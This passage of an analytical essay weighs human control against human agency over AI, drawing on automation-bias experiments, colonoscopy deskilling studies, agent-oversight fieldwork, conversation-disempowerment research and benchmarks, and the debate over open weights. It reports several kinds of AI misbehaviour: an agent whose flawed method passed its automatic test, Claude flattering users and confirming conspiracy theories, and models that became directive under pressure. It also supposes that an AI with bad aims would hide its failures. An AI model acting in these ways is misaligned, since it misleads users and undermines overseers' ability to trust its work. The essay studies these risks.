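The 79.8% figure probably exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, and some participants would have given them anyway. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. The participants were also not trained overseers, and those who consulted the chatbot may have been more trusting than the rest.

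Even so, the figures show why the power to override may not improve results. Suppose a system is wrong in 50 cases out of 1,000, and its overseer, like the people who consulted the chatbot, rejects 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. The overseer would stop about 10 errors but overrule about 69 correct answers. A real overseer might do better, but somebody would have to measure this.

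### Speed and volume

People who doubt a machine's answer also need time to work out a better one. Shaw and Nave's second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. Without the chatbot, they answered 32.6% of questions correctly, compared with 46.9% for participants with unlimited time. The time limit did not make people noticeably more likely to follow wrong advice. But across the three experiments, people under time pressure who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong rejected its answer and found the right one only 6.2% of the time.

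Some systems are too fast for anyone to supervise as they run. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injection, which engineers control by setting strict limits beforehand. That works because they understand the system and can define what it may do. Setting such limits is much harder with an AI agent that can change its plan halfway through a task.

Even when an overseer has no need to hurry, there may be too much to read. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a test of five AI agents that worked together. Researchers asked them which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer with two city names. Reading the log at 240 words a minute would take half an hour, so an overseer checking 20 such answers would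 need 10 hours.

### Loss of skill

Overseers can lose the ability to do the work they are checking. *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and may become less able to notice what a contract has left out. Better AI can make this worse, because people hand over more of the work and get less practice.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen, but used it only on some days. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after.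 The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, an expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. He also doubts that doctors who averaged more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

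*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no loss of skill in a Norwegian trial. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, of whom 7 were inexperienced |
| Second measurement without AI | While doctors still used AI on other days | After the AI had gone |
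| What doctors had to find | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Success before using AI | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| Success without AI afterwards | 22.4% | 30.0% |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect might fade once doctors stop using AI. That would reassure a hospital that loses its AI system, but it is less reassuring about overseers, who normally work alongside the machine every day, as the Polish doctors did. Neither study measured how well doctors notice growths that the AI misses while it is running, which is the ability that matters most for oversight.

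AI may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better than those who trained conventionally, but the study included only six people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. Loss of skill is a plausible danger, but nobody has shown that using AI generally causes it.

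### What scientists could see of an agent's work

Skilled overseers with enough time can still lack the information they need. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists test how well AI agents, including Claude Code and Codex, carry out ordinary research tasks. They identify three ways to oversee an agent: steering it beforehand, monitoring it in real time, and auditing its work afterwards.

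An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly, then average those figures across the group, but the agent used one fly to represent all of them. If three flies had average speeds of 10, 20 and 30 millimetres per second, an agent that looked only at the second would report the correct group average of 20 by luck. Something similar happened in the laboratory, and the answer passed the automatic test. The scientists discovered the error only when they audited how the agent had worked.

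Such reviews are slow, and they may come after the damage is done. The relevant records are also scattered across plans, messages and logs. The agent's own explanation is not a reliable substitute, because it may be incomplete or wrong.

To monitor agents in real time, an overseer needs a few signals that reveal problems quickly. The lead researcher, whom the report calls Ryo, looked at a graph of a fly's left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls, and if they rise together something has gone wrong. But the graph can look fine even when every label is off by one video frame. This can happen when an agent moves data between two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one. The scientists generally examined the agents' work after each run, so this case suggests what a useful live signal might look like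 but doesn't show how well people monitor agents live.

Steering means setting an agent's limits and instructions before it starts. The scientists disagreed about how much to tell it. With brief instructions, the agent made its own assumptions, some of them wrong. Detailed instructions risked doing the scientifically important part of the work for it, which defeats the purpose of delegating. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with detailed instructions but cost more to run.

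Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight has four components:

- knowledge of what the system can do and how it fails;
- observation of what it is doing, including the intermediate steps;
- control over its tools, data and permissions;
- intervention in time to prevent or repair a failure.

They found that companies tend to provide for intervention, and sometimes control, but neglect the other two. A confirmation button is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done, but a pause button doesn't help a user who can't tell when to press it. The evidence is qualitative, and much of it comes from one laboratory. Still, these scientists knew the subject and were looking for errors, so most users would probably find oversight harder.

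### Blame without power

An overseer who could not have caught an error may still take the blame for it. In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* quotes her as writing that the human in a complex automated system may become a component that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the system fails.

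One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and made it worse, and many accounts blamed human error. The operators had ample authority over the reactor but did not know the valve was open. Elish's evidence comes from accident histories, which show how blame can shift to operators but not how often it does.

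Some philosophers and psychologists would say that such blame is misplaced by definition. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), a report on a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, includes one such account, presented there by Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz. They argue that overseers are effective only if they have enough power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the facts, and fitting intentions. They also hold that an overseer is effective if and only if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. So a well-meaning overseer who is ineffective because she lacks power or information isn't morally responsible for the result.

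The threat of blame can make overseers less careful. Allan Tucker, another expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, notes that a doctor who wrongly overrules an AI system will have to defend that decision. Agreeing with the system may therefore look safer. A hospital that punishes mistaken overrides more than mistaken agreement would encourage automation bias in its doctors.

### Green's case against oversight rules

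Ben Green based an argument about policy on these weaknesses in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that called for such oversight and argued that people are unable to do what the policies expect of them. He argued that the policies therefore create a false sense of security, help governments justify using flawed or controversial algorithms, and let agencies and suppliers shift responsibility to frontline staff.

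Suppose a benefits agency's software wrongly refuses 100 people, and staff who review every refusal correct 20 of the mistakes. Those 20 people are better off than they would be with the software alone. But if the promise of human review persuaded parliament to allow the software, the review requirement may have left the other 80 worse off.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that case before the agency could go ahead. This seems reasonable, since a hospital should not rely on an alarm it has never tested.

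Later evidence on Green's first claim, that people can't do the job, is mixed. The chatbot experiments support it. But Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and found no evidence that people followed an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. This counts against the idea that officials are especially prone to defer to machines. It doesn't show that they are good at catching errors, since they might defer too much to experts as well.

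The claim that oversight rules legitimise bad algorithms is harder to test, because researchers would need to know which algorithms governments would have rejected without the promise of human review. Governments have an incentive to use oversight this way, but the studies of individual overseers don't show how often governments do so.

### Do better conditions repair oversight?

Defenders of human oversight can reply that most of these failures come from bad oversight. People with too little time and information will do badly, so organisations should give them training, time, authority and better interfaces.

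A working group at a Dagstuhl seminar of specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law defined human oversight as monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them to reduce risks. This definition includes some control, and the group called oversight effective only if it reduces the risks enough. To be effective, an overseer needs access to the facts, the power to change the outcome, self-control and appropriate intentions. Training and good design make oversight possible but are not themselves oversight. The group also described oversight as the last layer of protection, which depends heavily on the others.

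This reply risks becoming impossible to refute, because if every failure counts as bad oversight, no experiment could count against oversight. Langer and colleagues report a way to avoid this, which is to compare how a system performs with and without its overseers and measure how long they take to resolve a problem. The reply then depends on whether repairs to oversight produce measurable improvements.

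Some human overseers do reject a system's errors, and incentives and feedback can make them do so more often. In the third experiment by Shaw and Nave, 238 of 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told immediately whether they were right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

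The paid group still got only 45.5% right on questions where the chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 64.2% on a question without the chatbot. The experiment also can't show how much of the improvement came from the immediate feedback and how much from the money. Many overseers don't get immediate feedback, and a benefits handler may never find out that she refused the wrong person.

Interfaces can also help by making people think before they accept an AI's answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes earlier research on this approach, called "cognitive forcing", which can involve making people wait for the AI's explanation. It reduced their reliance on incorrect predictions. *Think First, Verify Always* (2025) proposes similar delays, prompts and checklists for high-stakes decisions. These measures all take time, so an employer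 who sets a target of 120 files a day will be tempted to remove them.

In related driving experiments, an automated car asked the driver to take over before it reached the same kind of obstacle, and nobody crashed. General instructions to stay alert had not prevented the earlier crashes. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* concludes that designers should either avoid relying on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver has to act.

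This works only if the car can tell that it needs help. The agent that used one fly to represent the group raised no alarm, because it had succeeded by its own test. An AI system with bad aims would have a reason not to raise one. So the best-supported repair is least useful against the danger that leads many people to want human control.

Other proposals are sensible but have less evidence to support them. Passi and Singh want users to be able to click on part of an agent's output and see the steps that produced it. They also want employers to specify who may halt an agent, withdraw its passwords or order it to repeat the work. Their cases show why these measures might help, but Passi and Singh did not test the measures.

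All this supports a conditional version of the defence. Good conditions make overseers better, sometimes by a lot, but an organisation can't assume its own are good enough. It could test them by planting known errors and counting how many its overseers catch, as an auditor might do with the council and its AI adviser. If they catch too few, the organisation should narrow what the system may do, because adding another person with the same screen and deadline is unlikely to help.

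### Why both sides need people to keep their skills

Deskilling is a problem for both those who put control first and those who put agency first. Control requires overseers who can recognise a bad decision and make a better one. People who put agency first value the same competence because it lets someone pursue their aims without depending on a machine or its owner. Viberg and colleagues point out that even deciding whether to use AI requires some thought.

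Advocates of control and advocates of agency need different people to be competent. A hospital that cares only about control could keep a few excellent doctors to check the AI and let everyone else's skills fade. An advocate of agency would object on behalf of the other doctors, who could no longer practise without the system, and of patients who wanted a second opinion that didn't depend on it. But people can lose a skill they never valued without losing much agency, while a control policy may require them to keep it. A doctor might happily give up searching for small growths to spend more time with patients, but the hospital would still need somebody who could find the growths the AI missed.

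Both sides therefore have reason to support regular practice without AI. Airline pilots already sometimes fly by hand to maintain their skills, as the *Straits Times* column notes. The Norwegian results give some hope that doctors could keep their skills too, though the trial did not test a programme of practice.

Practising without AI on real patients could lead doctors to miss more adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. If that gain held everywhere, a hospital that switched off its AI for 100 patients would find adenomas in about eight fewer of them. The Norwegian trial found no significant gain for experienced doctors, so the difference may be smaller when they practise. Doctors could also practise on recorded examinations, where a missed growth would harm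 nobody and they could find out straight away what they had overlooked.

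## Do obedient assistants weaken their users' agency?

The central empirical claim in the case for human agency is that an assistant can do exactly what a user asks and still leave that user less able to judge and act. The colonoscopy studies could test for a loss of skill by recording whether doctors found adenomas. Nobody keeps a similar record of how well people choose a partner or word an apology, yet the case rests partly on decisions like these. Researchers have begun to test the claim, mostly by examining real and simulated conversations and much less often by following users afterward.

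### What 1.5 million conversations contain

The largest study is *Who's in Charge?*, which appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Researchers from Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, during one week of December 2025.

They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might mislead her into thinking the forest is scrubland, or pressure her into ranking the economy above wildlife when that isn't her own view. Or she might understand what the forest is and care about it, but be too busy to write to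 the council herself, and submit the assistant's draft even though it doesn't express her view.

This definition covers what happens to a person in a particular situation, not what they are capable of. Losing a skill counts only if the person needed it to see, judge or act well, so forgetting how to navigate by the stars doesn't count for someone who has GPS. If a user could no longer write a difficult letter alone but always got the letter she wanted, that loss might not count either. The study therefore tests only part of the agency side's claim.

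The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what a person values, so they mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, which is whether a conversation is of a kind that could disempower someone. By this standard, a visit to a good doctor also has disempowerment potential, because the doctor controls the patient's medicines and much of what the patient understands about the illness.

One Claude model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest. Asking "should I send this now?" would count as mild potential for action distortion. Handing over significant but isolated decisions would be moderate, and handing over many decisions across different parts of life would be severe. Anthropic published these approximate rates:

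| Kind of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion, such as confirming a user's theory about a plot | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion, such as ruling that a partner is "toxic" | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion, such as scripting a user's messages to a partner | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, as did about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. The overall rates are low partly because some 40% of all the Claude conversations were about software development, where the figure was below 1%.

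The three kinds of potential are not equally relevant to obedience. Reality distortion came mostly from flattery, with Claude endorsing users' theories in words like "CONFIRMED". An honest assistant would not do that, so these cases are more evidence of a faulty assistant than of a danger in obedience. Action distortion is closer to the agency side's claim, because the user asks for a script and gets one. It was the rarest kind at the severe level but the most common at the moderate level. Anthropic describes users who asked "what should I do?" or "write this for me" and usually accepted the answer. These users handed over their decisions without Claude pushing them to, and Claude complied.

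### How much harm the researchers saw

Evidence of actual harm was scarcer than evidence of potential harm. The researchers looked for signs that users had acted on a false belief or regretted following Claude's advice. They found apparent harm from reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100) and from action distortion in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600). Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Others ended relationships because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and most of them kept believing the theories.

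The researchers think these figures are too low, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to tell the chatbot. That is plausible, but a low rate of false alarms can also inflate the count of something rare. A 0.076% rate of severe reality distortion would mean about 1,140 conversations. If the model wrongly gave that rating to one ordinary conversation in 2,000, about 750 of those would be mistakes. In the researchers' checks, the model's rating fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which isn't precise enough to rule this out. The researchers also warn against treating the rates as exact.

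The study also has no comparison group. People regret some messages they write on their own, and the transcripts can't show whether using Claude makes this more common.

A later study of Claude conversations is more reassuring. Anthropic let Stanford's SALT Lab design its own analysis of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. In more than half, people delegated work that affects others or is hard to undo. But people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of the conversations, and they usually adapted what Claude produced. The two studies are compatible, because most users can be in charge while a small minority hand over too much. Setting the direction is also closer to control than to agency, since someone can dictate the tone and length of a message to her husband and still have taken her opinion of him from the assistant.

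### Rising rates and high ratings

To look for a trend, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, because Anthropic keeps these longer. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. A shift towards personal subjects explains only part of this, since the share also rose within those subjects. The rise began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued for months, so the new models are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

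Some of the increase may only reflect a change in which conversations people rate. Suppose 1,000 people each rate a conversation in one month. Of these conversations, 400 are rated to complain about broken code and 30 (3%) have disempowerment potential. If a better model cuts the complaints to 100, the total falls to 700, and the same 30 conversations make up 4.3% of it. The researchers mention this possibility and can't rule it out.

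They also found that, for all three kinds, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Ratings fell below average where users seemed to have acted against their own values. The drop partly reflects the method, because the researchers used expressions of regret as one sign of such cases. Users who had adopted false beliefs kept giving high ratings, so a developer who relied on thumbs-up data would conclude that they were satisfied.

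Developers often train assistants with a *preference model*, which predicts which answer people would choose. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 answers to each, and let one of Anthropic's preference models pick the best. Its picks were disempowering about as often as answers chosen at random. This result supports Mitelut and colleagues' argument that training for approval may not protect agency, but it gives no sign that such training makes disempowering answers much more common.

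### HumanAgencyBench

Another way to test the claim is to give many assistants the same requests. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) did this in *HUMANAGENCYBENCH* for six kinds of behaviour that they think support a user's agency. For each kind, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 requests from imaginary users and scored their quality. The researchers kept the best 2,000, sorted them into 500 groups of similar requests and took the most typical one from each group. Twenty assistants answered the resulting 3,000 requests, 500 for each kind of behaviour. Another model, o3, graded each answer out of 10, deducting points for each fault.

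In one test, a statistics student asks for help working out why a measure of her model's fit keeps falling as she adds variables, but doesn't want a direct explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 10 points for suggesting a small experiment and asking guiding questions, while Claude 3 Haiku scored 0 for explaining the answer.

| Behaviour | What happens in a typical test | Average | Some results |
|---|---|---|---|
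| Asking clarifying questions | The request lacks crucial information | 12.8% | One Claude model scored 66.9%; 12 of the 20 models scored under 10% |
| Avoiding value manipulation | The user cares more about something odd, such as palindromic numbers, than about money | 41.6% | Meta 56.2%, xAI 50.2%, Anthropic 23.3% |
| Correcting misinformation | A dense paragraph contains one false claim | 30.7% | Anthropic 34.8%, OpenAI 34.0%, Google 22.2% |
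| Deferring important decisions | The user wants the assistant to make a life decision and promises to act on it | 38.7% | Anthropic 60.7%, Google 42.5%, OpenAI 21.2% |
| Encouraging learning | A student wants guidance without the answer | 30.5% | xAI 48.3%, other developers 27.7–33.1% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | The user proposes a personal or professional relationship | 37.2% | All six Anthropic models were in the top eight |

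Many of the failures behind these poor scores have nothing to do with obedience. The student asked not to be told the answer, so an assistant that tells her is disobeying. The tests on value manipulation also reward an assistant for going along with the user. Obedience and agency conflict directly only in the tests on important decisions and social boundaries. When a user insisted that the assistant make a life decision for them, the typical assistant expressed some hesitation and then recommended what to do. This supports the agency side's view of how obedient systems behave, but it can't show what happens to people who follow the recommendation.

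Anthropic's models were the best at leaving decisions to the user and the worst at accepting unusual values. Both results may come from a tendency to push back, which helps users who are about to give up a decision but hinders those who have already made one.

People also disagree about what supporting agency looks like. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people grade 900 of the answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, individual people's grades scored only 0.32 against the average of the others, while o3's grades scored 0.58 against the human average. On encouraging learning, agreement between o3 and people fell to 0.29.

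### Newer models and longer conversations

HumanAgencyBench gave each assistant a single message and used models from 2024 and 2025, which developers have since replaced. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, in conversations of up to six exchanges. It covered 809 good and bad behaviours drawn from 26 benchmarks. One AI model played a teenager or an adult who kept pushing the assistant to fail, and another judged whether the behaviour being tested had occurred.

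Support for agency and for learning was still weak. On agency and purpose, the models showed the desirable behaviour in 56.0% of conversations and avoided the undesirable one in 43.9%. For learning, the figures were 45.9% and 16.3%, both the lowest of the 14 subjects. For privacy and security, they were 80.6% and 72.8%. These figures can't be compared with the HumanAgencyBench scores to see whether assistants have improved, because the two projects used different tests and grading.

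Some failures showed up only in longer conversations. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a model that gave a user a balanced way to think about a job offer, but told the user to turn it down when pressed for a definite answer. Another model first asked for a student's own ideas but eventually supplied the whole essay.

*When AI helps too much* (Badawi and Dolatabadi, 2026) reports similar results from a test that used 1,576 real counselling conversations. Trained clinical reviewers graded the answers of five models. The longer a conversation went on, the more directive the models became and the fewer open-ended questions they asked.

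ImpactBench was designed as a stress test, so its scores don't show how often assistants behave this way in ordinary use. Experts who reviewed a sample of the conversations thought the simulated user applied significant or extreme pressure in 71% of them. Some of the standards are also demanding. If a learner asks which of two courses to take, an assistant that compares them carefully still fails unless it invites the learner to do some of the reasoning. MIT Media Lab also cautions that a model can pass the tests on agency without its users becoming any more autonomous.

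### A message ending a relationship

Suppose a nurse types, "Write the message ending my relationship." The assistant writes four kind, clear sentences, and she sends them.

A control test checks whether she directed the system and could have corrected or stopped it. She gave the instruction, the assistant followed it, and she read the draft before it went anywhere. She could have changed a word, asked for another version or closed the window. The assistant passes easily, even if a cautious designer also checks that it can't send messages by itself.

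A test of agency has to cover what happened before and after. In one version of the story, she made up her mind weeks ago after long talks with her sister, and she is bad at writing this sort of thing. The draft matches what she means, so the assistant has helped her act on her own decision.

In another version, she quarrelled with her boyfriend an hour ago and described the quarrel to the assistant. After hearing only her side, it told her that he was manipulative and that she deserved better. Her belief about him, her judgement of what the quarrel means and the words she sends may now come more from the assistant than from her. *Who's in Charge?* cites an experimental study by Cheng and colleagues in which people who discussed a conflict with a flattering AI became less willing to repair the relationship.

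The request, the draft and the result of the control test could be identical in both versions. An assistant that sees only the one-line request can't tell them apart, but it could ask, "Have you decided, and what do you most want him to know?" If she replies that she has decided, it should write the message. Answering takes her perhaps 20 seconds and will probably improve the draft anyway.

Asking isn't always right. If she is leaving someone violent, her safety matters more than practice at making decisions, and *Who's in Charge?* accepts this for people in acute crisis. A question can also be an empty gesture. The researchers' grading model sometimes graded two answers with the same advice differently because one added a phrase like "but you know best", which wouldn't help the nurse who has just quarrelled.

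### Who may say that a satisfied user has lost agency?

The nurse might be annoyed that researchers would count her conversation as potentially disempowering, since she got what she wanted and would have given it a thumbs up. If people prefer to be told what to do, it seems paternalistic for a company or a professor to decide that this is bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* acknowledges that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

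One reply is that the standard comes from the users themselves. Someone who writes "I should have listened to my own intuition" is applying her own values. That reply covers only people who come to regret what they did, so a different one is needed for those who adopted false beliefs and never regretted it. A man who wrongly thinks his neighbours are spying on him is mistaken about the neighbours, and correcting that mistake doesn't override his preferences.

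The difficult cases are those in which a user adopts an assistant's value judgement and never regrets it. In these cases the researchers rely on their own view that values are something "each person must discover for themselves". Many people reject this view. A devout man may believe that moral guidance should come from a teacher or a scripture, and an assistant that kept telling him to consult his own feelings would be imposing its maker's values on him.

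Another reply is that a thumbs up records how somebody felt about one conversation, which is weak evidence of how they want to live. It is weaker still for people in distress, who may want an answer tonight but not want to depend on an assistant next year. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and disempowerment potential was more common the more vulnerable the user seemed. But the weakness of the ratings as evidence doesn't show that most people who defer would rather not.

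Developers can't avoid the choice by doing nothing, because an assistant that always gives direct answers also influences people. They can leave more of the choice to users, for instance with a setting for how much the assistant should ask before it answers. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that an experienced user might prefer the assistant's best guess to a clarifying question, and this setting would let her choose that. But many people never change the default, so whoever sets it will still have a lot of influence.

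The paternalism objection is convincing against an assistant that refuses to help an adult, or keeps redirecting her after she has said what she wants. It is much less convincing against one that asks a single question, offers a setting or corrects a false belief. It is weakest for teenagers, whose parents and teachers already make them do some of their own thinking. Yet MIT Media Lab found that models offered small steps to try for themselves to teenagers less often than to adults, a gap of 26.7 percentage points.

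### Studies that would settle it

None of these projects followed users for long enough to learn whether they became less able to judge and act. *Who's in Charge?* mentions two randomised trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to people's wellbeing. Wellbeing is different from agency, though, so this finding doesn't show whether assistants weaken their users' agency.

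A better trial would randomly assign volunteers to spend a year with an ordinary assistant, an assistant that asks before it drafts or decides, or no assistant for personal matters. At the start, the volunteers would record what they value and handle several hard situations alone, such as answering an angry relative or choosing between two jobs. At the end, they would repeat the exercise without assistants, and judges who don't know which group anyone was in would assess the results. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial used the same order. Six months later, the volunteers would say which of the year's decisions they regretted. The group without an assistant is essential for comparison because people also regret decisions they make on their own.

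The trial would have to be large. If people regret 10% of major personal decisions without an assistant and 12% with one, and each volunteer reports on one decision, researchers would need about 3,800 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few universities could afford a trial that size, but an AI company could. Outsiders could then analyse the results, as the SALT Lab did with Claude's conversations.

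To address the paternalism objection, the volunteers could then try both kinds of assistant for a few months each, see their own results and choose one to keep. Their choice would be much better evidence of what people want than a thumbs up.

If people with ordinary assistants did as well unaided as everybody else and had no more regrets, the agency side's claim would be wrong about individuals, at least over a year. If they did worse and then switched assistants, the claim would be right, and the charge of paternalism would be much weaker. If they did worse but kept the ordinary assistant after seeing the results, the loss of ability would be real, but whether anyone else should try to prevent it would no longer be an empirical question.

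## Who should hold control, and which decisions should stay with people?

Someone who keeps using an assistant that weakens her has at least chosen to. People have much less say over an AI system that a company or government owns and that affects everyone. Neither "human control" nor "human agency" specifies which humans, so a system could be under perfect human control and still leave all but a few people with less agency.

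### When one owner has all the control

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares powerful AI to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with perhaps 50 million inhabitants who are each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He worries that this country might have bad aims of its own, and also that it might follow the orders of a dictator or a rogue company.

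That owner could have every aspect of control on Nyholm's list, including the power to monitor the system, change it and switch it off. Better control would make matters worse for everybody else. A tyrant whose AI systems never refuse to spy on journalists, for example, is more dangerous than one whose systems sometimes refuse.

The companies that build AI could become such owners. In September 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, warned that people could lose control of the future to AI, or that one person or company could use it to force a worldview on everyone else (The Western Journal, *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way*). Amodei said in an interview that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and people making decisions about AI (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*). When the interviewer asked who had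 elected him and Altman, he answered that nobody had (tportal, *Amodei proziva Big Tech, LeCun optužuje za manipulaciju*). Hashim concludes that no developer should decide whether its own model is safe to release (*GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*).

### Spreading powerful AI or containing it

One remedy is to give powerful AI to so many people that nobody can use it to dominate the rest. Developers can do this by publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Leading figures in the industry published competing plans in July 2026, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* describes their disagreement as being over whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or from containing it.

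| Date | Who | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | A standards body, funded by industry and overseen by the US government, to test models before release |
| 24 July | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Support for open-weight models, in a letter that other companies could sign |
| 27 July | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Mandatory safety tests, and tighter controls on chips and on copying a model's abilities from its answers |
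| 28 July | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | "Personal superintelligence" for as many people as possible |
| 28 July | More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies | International tools for slowing development if AI starts to escape human control |

OpenAI and Google signed Huang's letter although they mostly sell access to closed models. Anthropic was the only leading developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Both sides have commercial reasons for their views, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and Anthropic competes with models that people can run without paying it. Those interests justify checking both arguments carefully, but they don't refute either.

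Huang argues that open models give defenders better tools against hackers. Zuckerberg argues that wide access protects people from a future controlled by a few companies and governments. Altman made a similar case in 2025. According to The Decoder's *"Unlimited genius" for all*, he feared that authoritarian governments would otherwise use AI for mass surveillance, and he suggested giving everyone a "compute budget".

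One objection to releasing a model's weights is that nobody can recall them. If a company learns that criminals are using its closed model to break into hospitals, it can cut them off the same day. If the criminals have downloaded an open model's weights, neither the company nor any government can do much about the copies. Releasing the weights therefore reduces the owner's power over other people, but it also makes it harder for anyone to control how the model is used.

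Whether it is safer for one company or many groups to control a model depends partly on how often the groups can stop each other from misusing it. As a made-up example, suppose a single company has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe with its model. If 1,000 groups hold the model instead, and each has a 0.01% chance each year of trying to cause a catastrophe, there is about a 9.5% chance that at least one will try in a given year (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). But if the other groups can stop 95% of attempts, the yearly chance of a catastrophe falls to about 0.5%, half the risk from the single company.

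Defenders will succeed more often against some kinds of attack than others. Software companies can use the same model as the attackers to find flaws in their own software, and can sometimes fix them within days. An engineered disease could spread for months before anybody had a vaccine. The argument for spreading AI abilities is therefore much stronger for some abilities than for others, and a rule that treats all powerful models alike will probably be wrong about some of them.

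Giving everyone the same model doesn't give them the same power. Amodei expects that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it. If one person can run a single copy at home and a company can run a million, the company has a million times as much labour. Large employers already have that many workers, but workers can quit, go on strike or talk to a reporter.

It also matters whom each copy works for. The Foundation for American Innovation's *New Perspectives on AI Agentiality and Democracy* (2024) recommends asking this about every AI agent. nextpit's *Meta Superintelligence* quotes Zuckerberg on "putting this power into people's hands". But a personal assistant that runs on Meta's computers, on terms Meta can change, would spread the use of AI much further than control over it.

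Altman supports open models but also wants the government to be able to slow development. The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* quotes him as saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's agency, though he would not accept a serious risk of losing control to AI. That principle seems reasonable, but someone still has to decide which models carry such a risk.

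### Who checks the gatekeeper?

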